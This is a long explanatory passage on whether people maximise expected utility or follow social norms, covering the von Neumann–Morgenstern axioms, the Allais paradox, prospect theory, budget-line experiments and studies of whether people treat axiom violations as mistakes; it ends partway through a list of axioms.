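# Do People Maximise Expected Utility or Follow Social Patterns? The Psychological and Historical Evidence

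## What the two accounts of human action claim and how they could be told apart

Economists, sociologists and philosophers have long disagreed about why people act as they do. On one account, people compare the likely results of their options and choose the one they expect to turn out best. Expected-utility theory is the precise form of this account, and much of economics builds on it. On the rival account, which sociologists and anthropologists have tended to favour, people mostly do what custom, role and rule prescribe for someone in their position, and only occasionally weigh results.

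Both accounts can often explain the same event. In *The cultural and the agentic* (2017), the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle gives the example of his local bakery, where nobody haggles and the baker charges every customer the same price however few loaves remain. The baker and customers may have inherited a rule about prices that they follow without much thought. Or fixed prices may suit everyone, because customers would rather not bargain over each loaf and the baker values their return more than an extra pound or two from someone in a hurry. Watching the shop for a day would not show which explanation is right. According to Nettle, inherited rules do not easily explain why some people drop a rule they decide is unfair, and individual choice does not easily explain why some people keep a norm when nobody could catch them breaking it.

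### Expected utility and its axioms

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes Amy, who sees a lost dog and wonders whether to approach it. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she will get it back to its owner, a 0.3 chance that it will simply run away, and a 0.1 chance that it will bite her first. Suppose that her utilities are 10 for returning the dog, −40 for a bite, and 0 if the dog simply runs away or she walks past. Approaching then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−40) = 2, which is higher than the 0 for walking past, so Amy approaches. For someone with the same beliefs who dreads dog bites more and gives them a utility of −90, approaching has an expected utility of 6 − 9 = −3, so that person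 walks past.

Nobody finds a number like −40 by looking inward. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover such numbers from a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The method works if the preferences satisfy certain axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
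- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves the person's preference between them unchanged.

These are conditions of consistency, and some are easier to defend than others. The "money pump" argument supports transitivity. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and who starts with z, should be willing to pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z, ending up with z again but three fees poorer. Independence also has an intuitive defence. If two gambles pay the same on tails and one pays a better prize on heads, a person can do no worse by taking that one. But the French economist Maurice Allais attacked this axiom with a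 famous pair of choice problems. To examine continuity, Hausman imagines a man who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to death by slow torture. Continuity implies that he would accept some chance of torture, above zero, for the sake of the larger sum, but it is hard to call him irrational for refusing. It is also not obviously foolish to be unable to rank two options.

Hausman also lists, separately, the assumption that people treat a gamble in several stages as the same as a one-stage gamble with the same final chances. This excludes anyone who prefers the gamble in stages because they enjoy the suspense.

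Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that if a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The converse also holds. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the scale is otherwise fixed. To measure Amy's utilities, we can set a bite at 0 and a returned dog at 1, then ask her what chance of returning the dog, with a bite as the only alternative, would be as good to her as the dog running away for certain. If she answers 0.8, the utility of the dog running away is 0.8. Approaching then has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84, against 0.8 for walking past. Multiplying these utilities by 50 and subtracting 40 gives the earlier figures.

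The theorem is narrower than the phrase "maximising utility" suggests. Utility here is a record of preference, and Hausman warns against treating it as a kind of pleasure that people try to accumulate. Approaching the dog has more utility for Amy because she prefers to approach it; the utility is not her reason for approaching. The theorem does not restrict what she wants, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy the axioms. It also does not imply that she calculates utilities in her head. She is an as-if maximiser, meaning that she chooses as though she were maximising some utility function, whatever goes on in her mind.

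No theorem can establish whether real people satisfy the axioms. Philosophers often use expected utility only as a standard for how people should decide. Classical economists often used it to describe how people actually decide, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

### Custom, convention, norm and role

The social account has no central theorem, and its terms need more careful definition. A custom is a way of acting that a group has kept up over time, for whatever reason. A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, though a different one would have worked as well. The standard example is which side of the road people drive on. Once everyone else drives on the right, each driver wants to do the same.

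There is usually some temptation to break a social norm. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri limits the term to rules for situations where people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (a descriptive expectation, which Bicchieri calls "empirical") and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need the prospect of punishment or reward, while others comply because they find what others expect of them reasonable.

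On this definition a norm can exist even if nobody follows it, because people may have the conditional preference but lack the expectations it depends on. Bicchieri takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and repayment but went to great lengths to avoid situations where they applied. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone and in secret. An observer who looked only for acts of sharing would have concluded that the Ik had no sharing norm, even though it explained much of what they did.

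Bicchieri also uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show how a norm changes a person's preferences. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cares only about the money likes lone defection best, then joint cooperation, then joint defection, then lone cooperation, and so defects whatever the other does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose expectations are met, ranks joint cooperation first, joint defection second, lone defection third and lone cooperation last. That player's best move depends on what the other does, and if the partner turns out to be a defector, the norm-follower may well go back to defecting.

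Philosophers disagree about what motivates people to follow social norms. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, defines a social norm as a shared standard that members of a group understand as authoritative for them, and argues that this sense of authority is needed to explain why people comply. Incentives cannot fully explain compliance, because someone must be willing to reward and punish. Bicchieri attributes the motive to each person's beliefs and desires, and on her view the norm would cease to exist without them.

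A role is a position that brings duties and aims with it. Anderson's example is the member of Congress, who works through the committees because that is the best way to get laws passed. A purely self-interested member could just collect the salary and perks without trying to pass laws. The aim of passing laws comes with the office, though the member may calculate carefully how to achieve it.

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber distinguished four types of social action. In instrumentally rational action, a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. Value-rational action comes from a belief that some conduct is right in itself, whatever its results. Affectual action expresses a feeling, and traditional action follows ingrained habit. Weber thought that most everyday conduct came close to the traditional type, and that real actions usually mixed the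 types. His categories suggest that the two accounts are not the only candidates. A pacifist who refuses to fight when all the neighbours are enlisting is not following the crowd, and may not be comparing results either.

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen restated the contrast as two sets of questions that people may ask before acting. Under a "logic of consequences", people ask what their alternatives are, what they value, and how each alternative would affect what they value. Under a "logic of appropriateness", they ask what kind of situation they are in, who they are, and how appropriate different actions are for them in it. March and Olsen explain in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. The rules need not be good, and March and Olsen count blood feuds among the things people do because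 they are appropriate.

March and Olsen's second set of questions can take thought to answer. If someone sitting next to a doctor at a dinner party starts describing a chest pain, the doctor has to decide whether this is conversation or a consultation, and whether to answer as a guest or as a physician. So a long pause before acting doesn't prove that someone is weighing results. March and Olsen did not think either logic could explain human action alone, and they expected people to use both.

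### Four claims about maximisers

Much of the dispute comes from treating several claims as one. Olsen (2007), in *Understanding Institutions and Logics of Appropriateness*, sums up the rational-actor view of politics as exchange among "calculating, self-interested actors maximizing their expected utility". This combines at least three claims: people calculate, they are selfish, and their choices are consistent. A fourth, that people care only about outcomes, is often assumed without being stated. Each claim can be true of a person when the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

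A single choice cannot violate transitivity or independence unless we assume something about what the person wants, so a test of consistency needs several related choices by the same person, made close enough together that their tastes have not changed. Interpreting those choices also requires knowing what the person believes. Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison beside a sleeping Juliet because he thinks she is dead. If we ignored this belief, we would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with her. Experimenters who want to test the axioms therefore tell people the prizes and the odds.

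People's choices alone can't show whether they calculate. Someone with long experience may make the same choices as someone who calculates, and a person who does calculate may get the answer wrong. It helps to know how people reached a choice, including how long they took, which facts they looked up first, and what happens when they are distracted or in a hurry. People's own reports are less helpful. Bicchieri describes someone who tells the truth almost automatically and has never considered what he would do in a world of liars. If asked, he may realise that he would start lying too, which would mean his honesty had always depended on a belief about others, even though he never thought about it.

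An experimenter can test whether people care only about outcomes by holding the outcomes fixed and changing how they come about. If people will choose an unequal split of money but will not tell a lie that produces the same split, they care about something besides the final payoffs. Anderson reports that the economists Avner Ben-Ner and Louis Putterman allow for such "process-regarding" preferences, alongside preferences about oneself and about other people. Someone who repays a debt to a person they hate, for example, acts from duty without any love for the person who benefits.

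The evidence on selfishness comes from choices in which helping or punishing someone costs money and can bring no later reward. Anderson describes experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which some participants played firms and others workers. The firms offered more pay than the enforceable level of effort justified, and the workers put in more effort than they had to. These results count against pure self-interest but not against consistency, since a generous worker can still have consistent preferences.

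Self-interest also covers more than money. A person may cooperate to gain status or to feel good, and Bicchieri would still call the motive self-interested. Unselfish conduct, in turn, may come from kindness rather than a norm, and she proposes a test to separate the two. An experimenter would find people who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they expect others to do the same, then tell them that the other player will move second and must do the opposite of what they do. They must now either be cheated or cheat the other player. Someone moved by benevolence should accept being cheated if the loss is small. Someone who was only following a norm of cooperation has no reason to, because the norm depended on others cooperating too.

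The social account contradicts two of the four claims, that people calculate results in most of what they do and that only outcomes matter. It is compatible with consistency, since a person who always keeps the same rules may be very consistent. It is also compatible with selfishness, since a man who obeys a norm purely for fear of gossip is acting selfishly while following the norm.

### When "maximising" has no content

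All of these tests depend on how we describe the options people choose between. If the description can include anything, no behaviour could refute expected utility theory. We could assign a utility of 1 to whatever a person actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else, and that person would maximise utility by definition.

The two accounts also hardly disagree when "preference" is used as economists use it, though this is less obvious. Hausman gives the example of Bonnie, who stayed in because she had promised to babysit. In everyday speech, she would have preferred to go out with her friends. Economists would say that the promise made her prefer to stay in. In their usage, anything that affects a choice, other than beliefs and constraints, does so through preferences, so a promise or a norm cannot compete with them.

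The economist Amartya Sen illustrated the difficulty with a dinner guest who is offered a bowl with one apple left in it and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. The guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, and no fixed ranking of the two options can produce both choices. The choices still make sense, because it is rude to take the last apple.

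A defender of consistency can redescribe the options so that the guest ranks "taking an apple and leaving one" first, "taking nothing" second and "taking the last apple" third, and maximises that ranking. But if every change of menu creates new options, no two choices can ever conflict. Hausman shows that redescription can make even someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x consistent, because x can count as one option when the alternative is y and as a different option when the alternative is z.

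The theory can be tested only if there is some limit on what may enter the utility function. The tightest limit in common use is that people care only about having more money for themselves. A single choice can refute that, such as paying to help a stranger. A looser limit allows social preferences, which give weight to what other people receive. This version fails if people choose differently between the same payoffs because a rule or a lie is involved. A still looser limit allows any outcome, as long as it is described without mentioning the other options available. Sen's guest is a counterexample to this version.

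Hausman takes his remedy from the philosopher John Broome, who would count two outcomes as distinct only if a rational person could have grounds for preferring one to the other. The rudeness of taking the last apple can therefore distinguish two outcomes, because it is a good reason to leave the apple, but an arbitrary change of name cannot. But the rule requires a view about which preferences are rational, and the axioms alone do not supply one.

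Anyone who wants to predict behaviour can check whether the new description has consequences beyond the case it was introduced to explain. If the guest dislikes taking the last apple, then the guest should take it on hearing that there is a full crate in the kitchen. In a 1957 book on game theory, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner who orders chicken when the menu has chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frogs' legs. One explanation is that the diner takes frogs' legs as a sign of a competent kitchen, where the steak will be good. In that case, a trusted friend's praise for the cook's steak should lead the diner to order it even from the shorter menu. The same friend's praise of the apples would not change the guest's choice, because the guest never doubted that they were good. Economists have since written utility functions with a term for norms, which can be checked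 in the same way.

### Social pattern, habit and copying for information

A social pattern, as the term is used here, is behaviour that a person keeps up because of what others do or expect. Conventions and social norms are social patterns, and so are the duties of a role to the extent that the holder performs them because others expect it. Much behaviour that looks social does not meet this definition. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and, as Bicchieri points out, expect one another to, but each would wear a coat anyway because it is cold.

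A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers without the person reconsidering its results. It may have begun as a social pattern, and it can outlast the reasons for it. Copying other people because they may know better, by contrast, is ordinary consequentialist reasoning that uses them as a source of information. A visitor to a strange town who picks the crowded restaurant over the empty one is treating the other diners as evidence about the food. She does not care whether they approve of her choice, and if she learned that they were all tourists from the same coach, she might well go to the empty one.

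| Behaviour | What keeps it going | What would be likely to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A familiar setting | A new setting, or enough bad results to break the habit |
| Copying for information | The belief that others know more | Better information of one's own |
| Convention | The wish to match what others do | Others' changing to a different rule |
| Social norm | Belief that others comply and think one ought to | The loss of either belief |
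| Moral rule | The person's own reasons for it | A change of mind about the rule itself |

A person can follow a pattern for several reasons in one afternoon. An English driver in a hired car in France keeps to the right because everyone else does, drifts to the left on an empty lane out of habit, and at an unmarked junction follows the car in front because its driver probably knows the way. To tell these causes apart, researchers need an experiment or a chance event that changes one condition and leaves the rest the same. Giving people the correct answer in private should stop them copying for information, but they may still agree aloud with a group whose disapproval they fear. If others change what they do, people following a convention should change too, but people acting out of habit may not.

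## How closely people fit expected utility in experiments on risky choice

Most experiments on expected utility offer people gambles with stated prizes and odds, then look for combinations of choices that no utility function could produce. For decades, economists concentrated on the independence axiom and wrote pairs of questions to reveal violations of it. Newer experiments collect dozens of choices from each person, enough to test the other axioms, and many people violate those as well.

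### The Allais problem

Allais devised his problem in 1952. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, gives the original version, with prizes in millions of French francs. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Gamble | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

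Many people choose A and D. It is hard to give up 100 million for certain, but once the prize is unlikely anyway, 500 million at 10% looks better than 100 million at 11%. Each choice is reasonable taken alone. For someone who maximises expected utility, though, choosing A over B means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

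Choosing D over C means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no utilities for the three prizes can produce both choices. This holds even if the person is very cautious or has little use for the extra 400 million.

Each gamble can be treated as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay 100 under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D, so under independence they should not affect the choice within either pair. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same choice in both pairs, between 100 for certain and ten chances in eleven of 500. Someone who would take the 100 should choose A and C, and someone who would take the gamble should choose B and D. This argument also assumes that splitting a gamble into stages makes no difference,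 so a person could choose A and D because they reject that assumption rather than independence.

According to Mongin, Allais thought that a prudent, rational person could choose A and D, and that expected utility was therefore wrong as a standard of rationality. He was not trying to describe how ordinary people behave, and economists did not treat the problem mainly as evidence about actual behaviour until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

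### Common ratios and prospect theory

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a similar pair of questions. In one, people could have 3 units of money for certain or a 0.8 chance of 4. In the other, they could have a 0.25 chance of 3 or a 0.2 chance of 4. The second question divides both chances in the first by four, so it amounts to a one-in-four chance of facing the first. Independence implies that people should answer both the same way. But 20% of people took the gamble on 4 in the first question and 65% took it in the second, according to *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026). Economists call this shift the common-ratio effect.

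Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, prospect theory, replaces expected utility's single function with two. A value function, v, measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now. It flattens as gains or losses grow and is steeper for losses than for gains. A weighting function, w, turns each probability into a decision weight. The weight is usually higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is large. To value a gamble, we multiply the value of each outcome by its weight and add the results.

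As an illustration, suppose that v(x) = √x for a gain of x and −2√x for a loss of x. For gambles with two outcomes, one weighting function that Lim and Strzalecki use is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With δ = 0.926 and γ = 0.377, one of their settings, the probabilities 0.2, 0.25, 0.8 and 1 get weights of 0.35, 0.38, 0.61 and 1. If utility is the square root of the payoff, the 0.8 chance of 4 is worth 0.61 × 2 = 1.22, less than the √3 = 1.73 for a certain 3. The 0.2 chance of 4 is worth 0.35 × 2 = 0.71 (using the unrounded weight), more than the 0.38 × 1.73 = 0.66 for the 0.25 chance of 3. So this person takes the certain 3 in one question and gambles on 4 in the other, as many of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did. Without the weighting, the person would choose the 3 both times, since 1.73 is more than 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.25 × 1.73 = 0.43 is more than 0.2 × 2 = 0.40.

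The value function matters more when the person can lose. A coin toss to win or lose 4 is worth 0.48 × 2 − 0.48 × 4 = −0.96, so the person refuses it.

Kahneman and Tversky's results have held up well when other researchers have asked the same questions. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit the time and place. The 1979 paper had 20 choices arranged into 13 contrasts, each designed to reveal a departure from expected utility. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated, as did 94% of the individual items, though some effects were smaller than in 1979. The original results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance or to peculiarities of the people tested. But because the questions were chosen to expose violations,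 the replication doesn't show how often people violate expected utility in risky choices generally.

### How robust the Allais and common-ratio effects are

The Allais effect depends a good deal on the prizes, the odds and the wording. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists the final probabilities instead of describing the gamble in stages. When the risky gamble divides its probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes, the effect tends to reverse, with more people making the opposite pair of inconsistent choices, B and C.

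This is a problem for theories built to explain the usual pattern, but it doesn't support expected utility either. A gamble's expected utility depends only on the final chances, not on how an experimenter describes them, so someone who maximised it would make neither pair of inconsistent choices. Stecher and colleagues (2020) propose instead that the usual pattern arises because people dislike the prospect of getting nothing. In the original problem, only A rules this out. Their experiments supported this "zero effect" but found little or no evidence that certainty as such had any special appeal.

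Random error creates another difficulty, especially for the common-ratio questions. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility but sometimes misjudges a gamble, and that utility equals the amount of money. The 0.8 chance of 4 then beats the certain 3 by 3.2 − 3 = 0.20, while the 0.2 chance of 4 beats the 0.25 chance of 3 by only 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. Errors of the same size will reverse the second preference more often than the first, so the two questions will get different proportions of answers even though nobody has violated independence. But errors that are equally likely in either direction can only move a person's choices towards an even split, not past it, so they don't by themselves explain a rise from 20% to 65%.

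In a 2024 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of error by asking people what each gamble was worth to them instead of having them choose between gambles, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that these valuation tests are biased even when people maximise expected utility with some error. They propose a stricter test using pairs of choices, and found the effect to be very common when they applied it to existing data. The dispute is now mostly about which kind of error people make, which neither side can settle by counting inconsistent answers.

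Lim and Strzalecki suggest keeping the choice between a 0.25 chance of 3 and a 0.2 chance of 4, but changing the other question so that the alternative to a certain 3 is a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.20, 3 with probability 0.75 and nothing with probability 0.05. The expected value of this gamble is 0.05 higher than a certain 3, the same margin as in the first question. If people maximise expected utility with random errors of this kind, the gamble on 4 should be equally popular in both questions. In the original Allais problem, the options already differ in the same way in both questions. Moving from B to A, or from D to C, adds 11 percentage points to the chance of 100, takes 10 from the chance of 500 and takes 1 from the chance of nothing. Simple random error therefore can't explain an Allais effect, though it may explain some of the common-ratio effect.

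### When a list of choices can refute the theory

Choosing A and D does not by itself violate any axiom, yet no utility function fits both choices, as the algebra shows. Independence connects them only through a third choice, between 100 for certain and ten chances in eleven of 500, which the person was not asked to make. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids this gap by assuming that we know the person's preference between every pair of lotteries, but experimenters only ever have a finite list. Lim and Strzalecki therefore strengthen independence so that it also applies when the gambles in two pairs differ in the same way, as A differs from B and C from D, even if the connecting choice is missing.

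Their result also shows that some large experiments can't test expected utility at all. Some researchers now draw gambles at random to avoid picking questions that favour a particular theory. If the prizes come from a continuous range, each new question almost always includes prizes that have not appeared before, so we can choose the utilities of those prizes to fit whatever the person does. Lim and Strzalecki prove that such data will fit expected utility with probability one, whatever the answers. They also found no violations in choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, even though the experimenters had rounded its prizes and odds.

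The data can test expected utility only if we add a restriction, such as that people prefer more money to less. When a question was repeated, Lim and Strzalecki used each person's more frequent answer. They found that 2,035 of 4,741 subjects had faced questions that could reveal a violation of this stricter version, and 414 of those had violated it. So a large dataset with no violations of expected utility may still provide no evidence for it.

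### Budget lines and the efficiency index

Each decision in a budget-line experiment is a choice among many options. The subject divides a sum of money between, say, red and blue tokens, and a coin toss determines which colour pays out. The prices change from round to round, so the subject must repeatedly weigh a larger possible payoff against a safer mixture. Economists analyse these choices much as they analyse household purchases.

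Suppose a subject has 60 to spend in one round, where red tokens cost 1 and blue tokens cost 2, and she buys 50 red and 5 blue. In a second round she has 80, red tokens still cost 1 but blue tokens now cost 4, and she buys 20 red and 15 blue. In the first round, she could have bought the 20 red and 15 blue for 50 and had 10 left over. In the second, she could have bought the 50 red and 5 blue for 70, again with 10 left over. Each choice implies that she prefers the combination she bought to the other one, so no utility function that rises with the number of tokens can fit both choices.

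The critical cost-efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat introduced in the early 1970s, measures how serious such an inconsistency is. We shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears, ignoring any alternative the subject could no longer have afforded. The 20 red and 15 blue cost 50/60, or 83.3%, of the first budget, and the 50 red and 5 blue cost 70/80, or 87.5%, of the second. Once we shrink the budgets to just under 87.5% of their original size, the second no longer covers the 50 red and 5 blue. The contradiction then disappears, so the index is 0.875. We can read this as the subject choosing as if she were wasting up to an eighth of her money. An index of 1 means her choices fit some utility function exactly.

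That is still a weak standard. Suppose red tokens cost 1 each and blue tokens cost 2, and a subject spends 60 on 10 red and 25 blue. He could have bought 25 red and 10 blue for 45, which give the same even chance of 10 or 25, and spent the remaining 15 on more of both colours. His purchase was therefore first-order stochastically dominated, meaning that another gamble he could afford gave at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. But if he always favours blue in this way, his index may still be 1, because a utility function that values blue tokens more than red ones can fit his choices. Such a preference is hard to defend when both colours are equally likely to pay and pay the same.

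### *Ever Since Allais*

*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) compared violations of independence with violations of the other axioms. In the experiment, 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA made 50 choices each. In each choice, the student divided a budget among three kinds of token, and each kind paid out in one of three equally likely events. The computer drew new budgets at random for every student. Each student was paid for one of the 50 rounds, picked at random.

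Using three tokens instead of two has two advantages. First, several rivals to expected utility make the same predictions when there are two equally likely events, but different ones when there are three. Second, three tokens make it possible to distinguish people whose preferences go in circles from people whose choices don't reveal a stable preference even between two options. With two tokens, any cycle of inconsistent choices contains a direct contradiction between two of them, like the one in the example above, but with three, a person could prefer x to y, y to z and z to x without ever contradicting herself over a single pair.

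Dembo and colleagues gave each student three scores on the scale of the efficiency index. The first is based on how far the budgets must shrink before the choices fit some utility function that rises with the number of tokens. The second is restricted to utility functions that respect first-order stochastic dominance, and the third to expected utility. A student's score can't rise as the requirements become stricter.

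| Choices must fit | Students who fit exactly | Students scoring above 0.95 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% | 0.968 |
| One that respects dominance | None | 28.0% | 0.898 |
| Expected utility | None | 16.1% | 0.874 |

The students' fit worsened most when the utility function had to respect dominance. At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of them failed this test, and only another 12% passed it but failed expected utility. For 143 of the 168 students (85.1%), the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the gap between the dominance score and the expected-utility score, and for 125 it was at least twice as large. For 65 students, the dominance and expected-utility scores were the same.

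One odd choice can pull the index down sharply, so Dembo and colleagues recalculated the scores on 1,000 random selections of 25 choices from each student. For 142 students, the gap before expected utility was still the larger one, by a statistically significant margin. They also ran simulations to check whether the test was too easy. Only about a fifth of simulated subjects who chose at random but never violated dominance scored above 0.9 for expected utility, compared with more than four-fifths in the same test with two tokens. The real students were also closer to expected utility than simulated subjects with similar dominance scores. So roughly respecting dominance doesn't by itself explain the small gap for independence.

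Most rivals to expected utility were designed to explain violations of independence. Weighted expected utility, rank-dependent utility and the later, "cumulative" version of prospect theory all relax independence but keep transitivity and dominance. The original prospect theory allowed violations of dominance, and Tversky and Kahneman revised it partly for that reason. A theory that keeps dominance can't score higher than the dominance score, so for most of these students it could improve only slightly on expected utility. Dembo and colleagues cite another analysis of the same data, which found that expected utility captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in students' choices on average, and its rivals captured 85.2%.

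Theories that give up transitivity don't solve the problem either. All 141 students whose choices failed to fit any utility function contradicted themselves directly over at least one pair of options. A theory of circular preferences can explain someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but it still implies a stable choice between any two of them.

Only one student in six scored above 0.95 for expected utility, so the result is not a defence of the theory. Independence did relatively well because the students had already departed so far from the more basic requirements. Still, the typical departure was modest in money terms, since a median expected-utility score of 0.874 corresponds to wasting at most about an eighth of the budget. Many students also chose in recognisable patterns. One bought nearly equal numbers of all three tokens, as an extremely risk-averse maximiser would. Another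 put almost everything into the cheapest token, as someone indifferent to risk would. A third spent roughly equal amounts on each, which fits a logarithmic utility function. These students would have scored the same whether they were weighing up risks or had settled on a simple rule in the first few rounds and stuck to it.

Decades of earlier experiments pointed to independence as the axiom people violate, but Dembo and colleagues note that most of them asked a few questions designed to test independence and took the other axioms for granted. Some experimental methods even hide violations of the other axioms. In a common one, people go down a list choosing between two gambles as the terms of one steadily improve, and they should switch to it once. Many switch back and forth, but experimenters often allow only one switch, which hides the inconsistency.

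The odds may also matter, because Allais effects are most likely when gambles involve small probabilities, and each event in the main experiment had a probability of one third. In a smaller dataset from 46 people, where two events had unequal probabilities, departures from independence were about as large as departures from transitivity and dominance. People could therefore depart from independence more in decisions about rare events, such as buying fire insurance, than they did in this laboratory.

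### Wider samples and professional traders

People in larger surveys don't fit expected utility any better than students at two American universities, who are not representative of people in general. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023) analysed 3,724 people from one Dutch and two American panels. Each person had made 25 choices between two equally likely payoffs. Only five people fitted expected utility exactly. On average, people chose a dominated option in six to nine of the 25 rounds. Many had a perfect efficiency index but were still far from fitting expected utility.

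This seems to contradict Dembo and colleagues, who found that requiring expected utility added little to the failures they had already counted. But Echenique and colleagues compare expected utility with any utility function at all, so the gap they report includes violations of dominance. They also measure how far prices, rather than budgets, would have to change for a person's choices to fit the theory, because someone who maximises expected utility and dislikes risk should buy relatively less of a token as its relative price rises. One person who stayed close to an equal split scored a perfect 1 for expected utility on the budget measure but was far from it on the price measure, because their small adjustments went in the wrong direction. How well people fit the theory therefore depends partly on whether we measure the cost of their mistakes or how their choices respond to prices.

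In these surveys, people who were younger, employed or better at reasoning tests came closer to expected utility. The theory also fitted poorly when people didn't know the odds. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) had people bet on draws from urns and on simulated share prices without telling them the probabilities. Most subjects' choices fitted some utility function, but the vast majority's choices didn't fit expected utility with any set of beliefs about the odds. Results were similar for students and members of an American survey panel.

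People whose living depends on judging risk may fit expected utility better than others. List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, gave an Allais problem to students and to professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. Both groups made some choices that violated expected utility, but the traders did so less often. Experience may have taught the traders to avoid the inconsistency, or people who choose more consistently may be more likely to become traders and stay in the job. A comparison between two existing groups can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show whether people who make such choices would want to take them back.

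Traders at work also have colleagues, clients, trading limits and a sense of what a good trader does. Subjects in all these experiments decide alone and for themselves, usually with exact odds in front of them, and no custom governs how many red tokens they should buy. This makes the experiments good tests of consistency, but it removes most of the influences that guide behaviour in the social account. A student who buys a dominated mixture of tokens is not obeying a norm, so the mistake is not evidence that people follow norms. And a perfect score would not show whether the same student would compare costs and benefits when deciding how much to spend on a friend's wedding present, where the odds are unknown and other people have views about the right amount.

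## Whether people who break the axioms regard it as a mistake

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais put his choice problems to the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected-utility theory, and Savage gave an inconsistent pair of answers. On reflection he changed his mind, and in 1954 he wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais disagreed that the original answers were an error, because he thought that a rational person could give them.

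If most people react as Savage did, expected utility is a standard they hold but fail to meet. It is not their standard if they keep their choices after seeing the conflict, even if economists find it attractive. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) traces the recent experiments on this question to the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who proposed in 2010 that researchers explain the axioms to people, show them what their choices imply, and see whether they still stand by those choices.

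### Choose the rules, choose the gambles, revise

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, on six axioms. Three were transitivity, independence and first-order stochastic dominance. The other three were:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: taking away an option that the person did not choose should not change the choice among the rest. Luce and Raiffa's diner, who orders steak only when the menu also has frogs' legs, breaks this axiom.
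- Branch independence: if two gambles share the same chance of the same prize, replacing that prize with another in both gambles should not change the preference between them. Choosing A and D in Allais's problem breaks this axiom, because the two questions differ only in whether a shared 89% chance pays 100 or nothing.
- Consistency: someone who chooses one gamble over another should do so every time.

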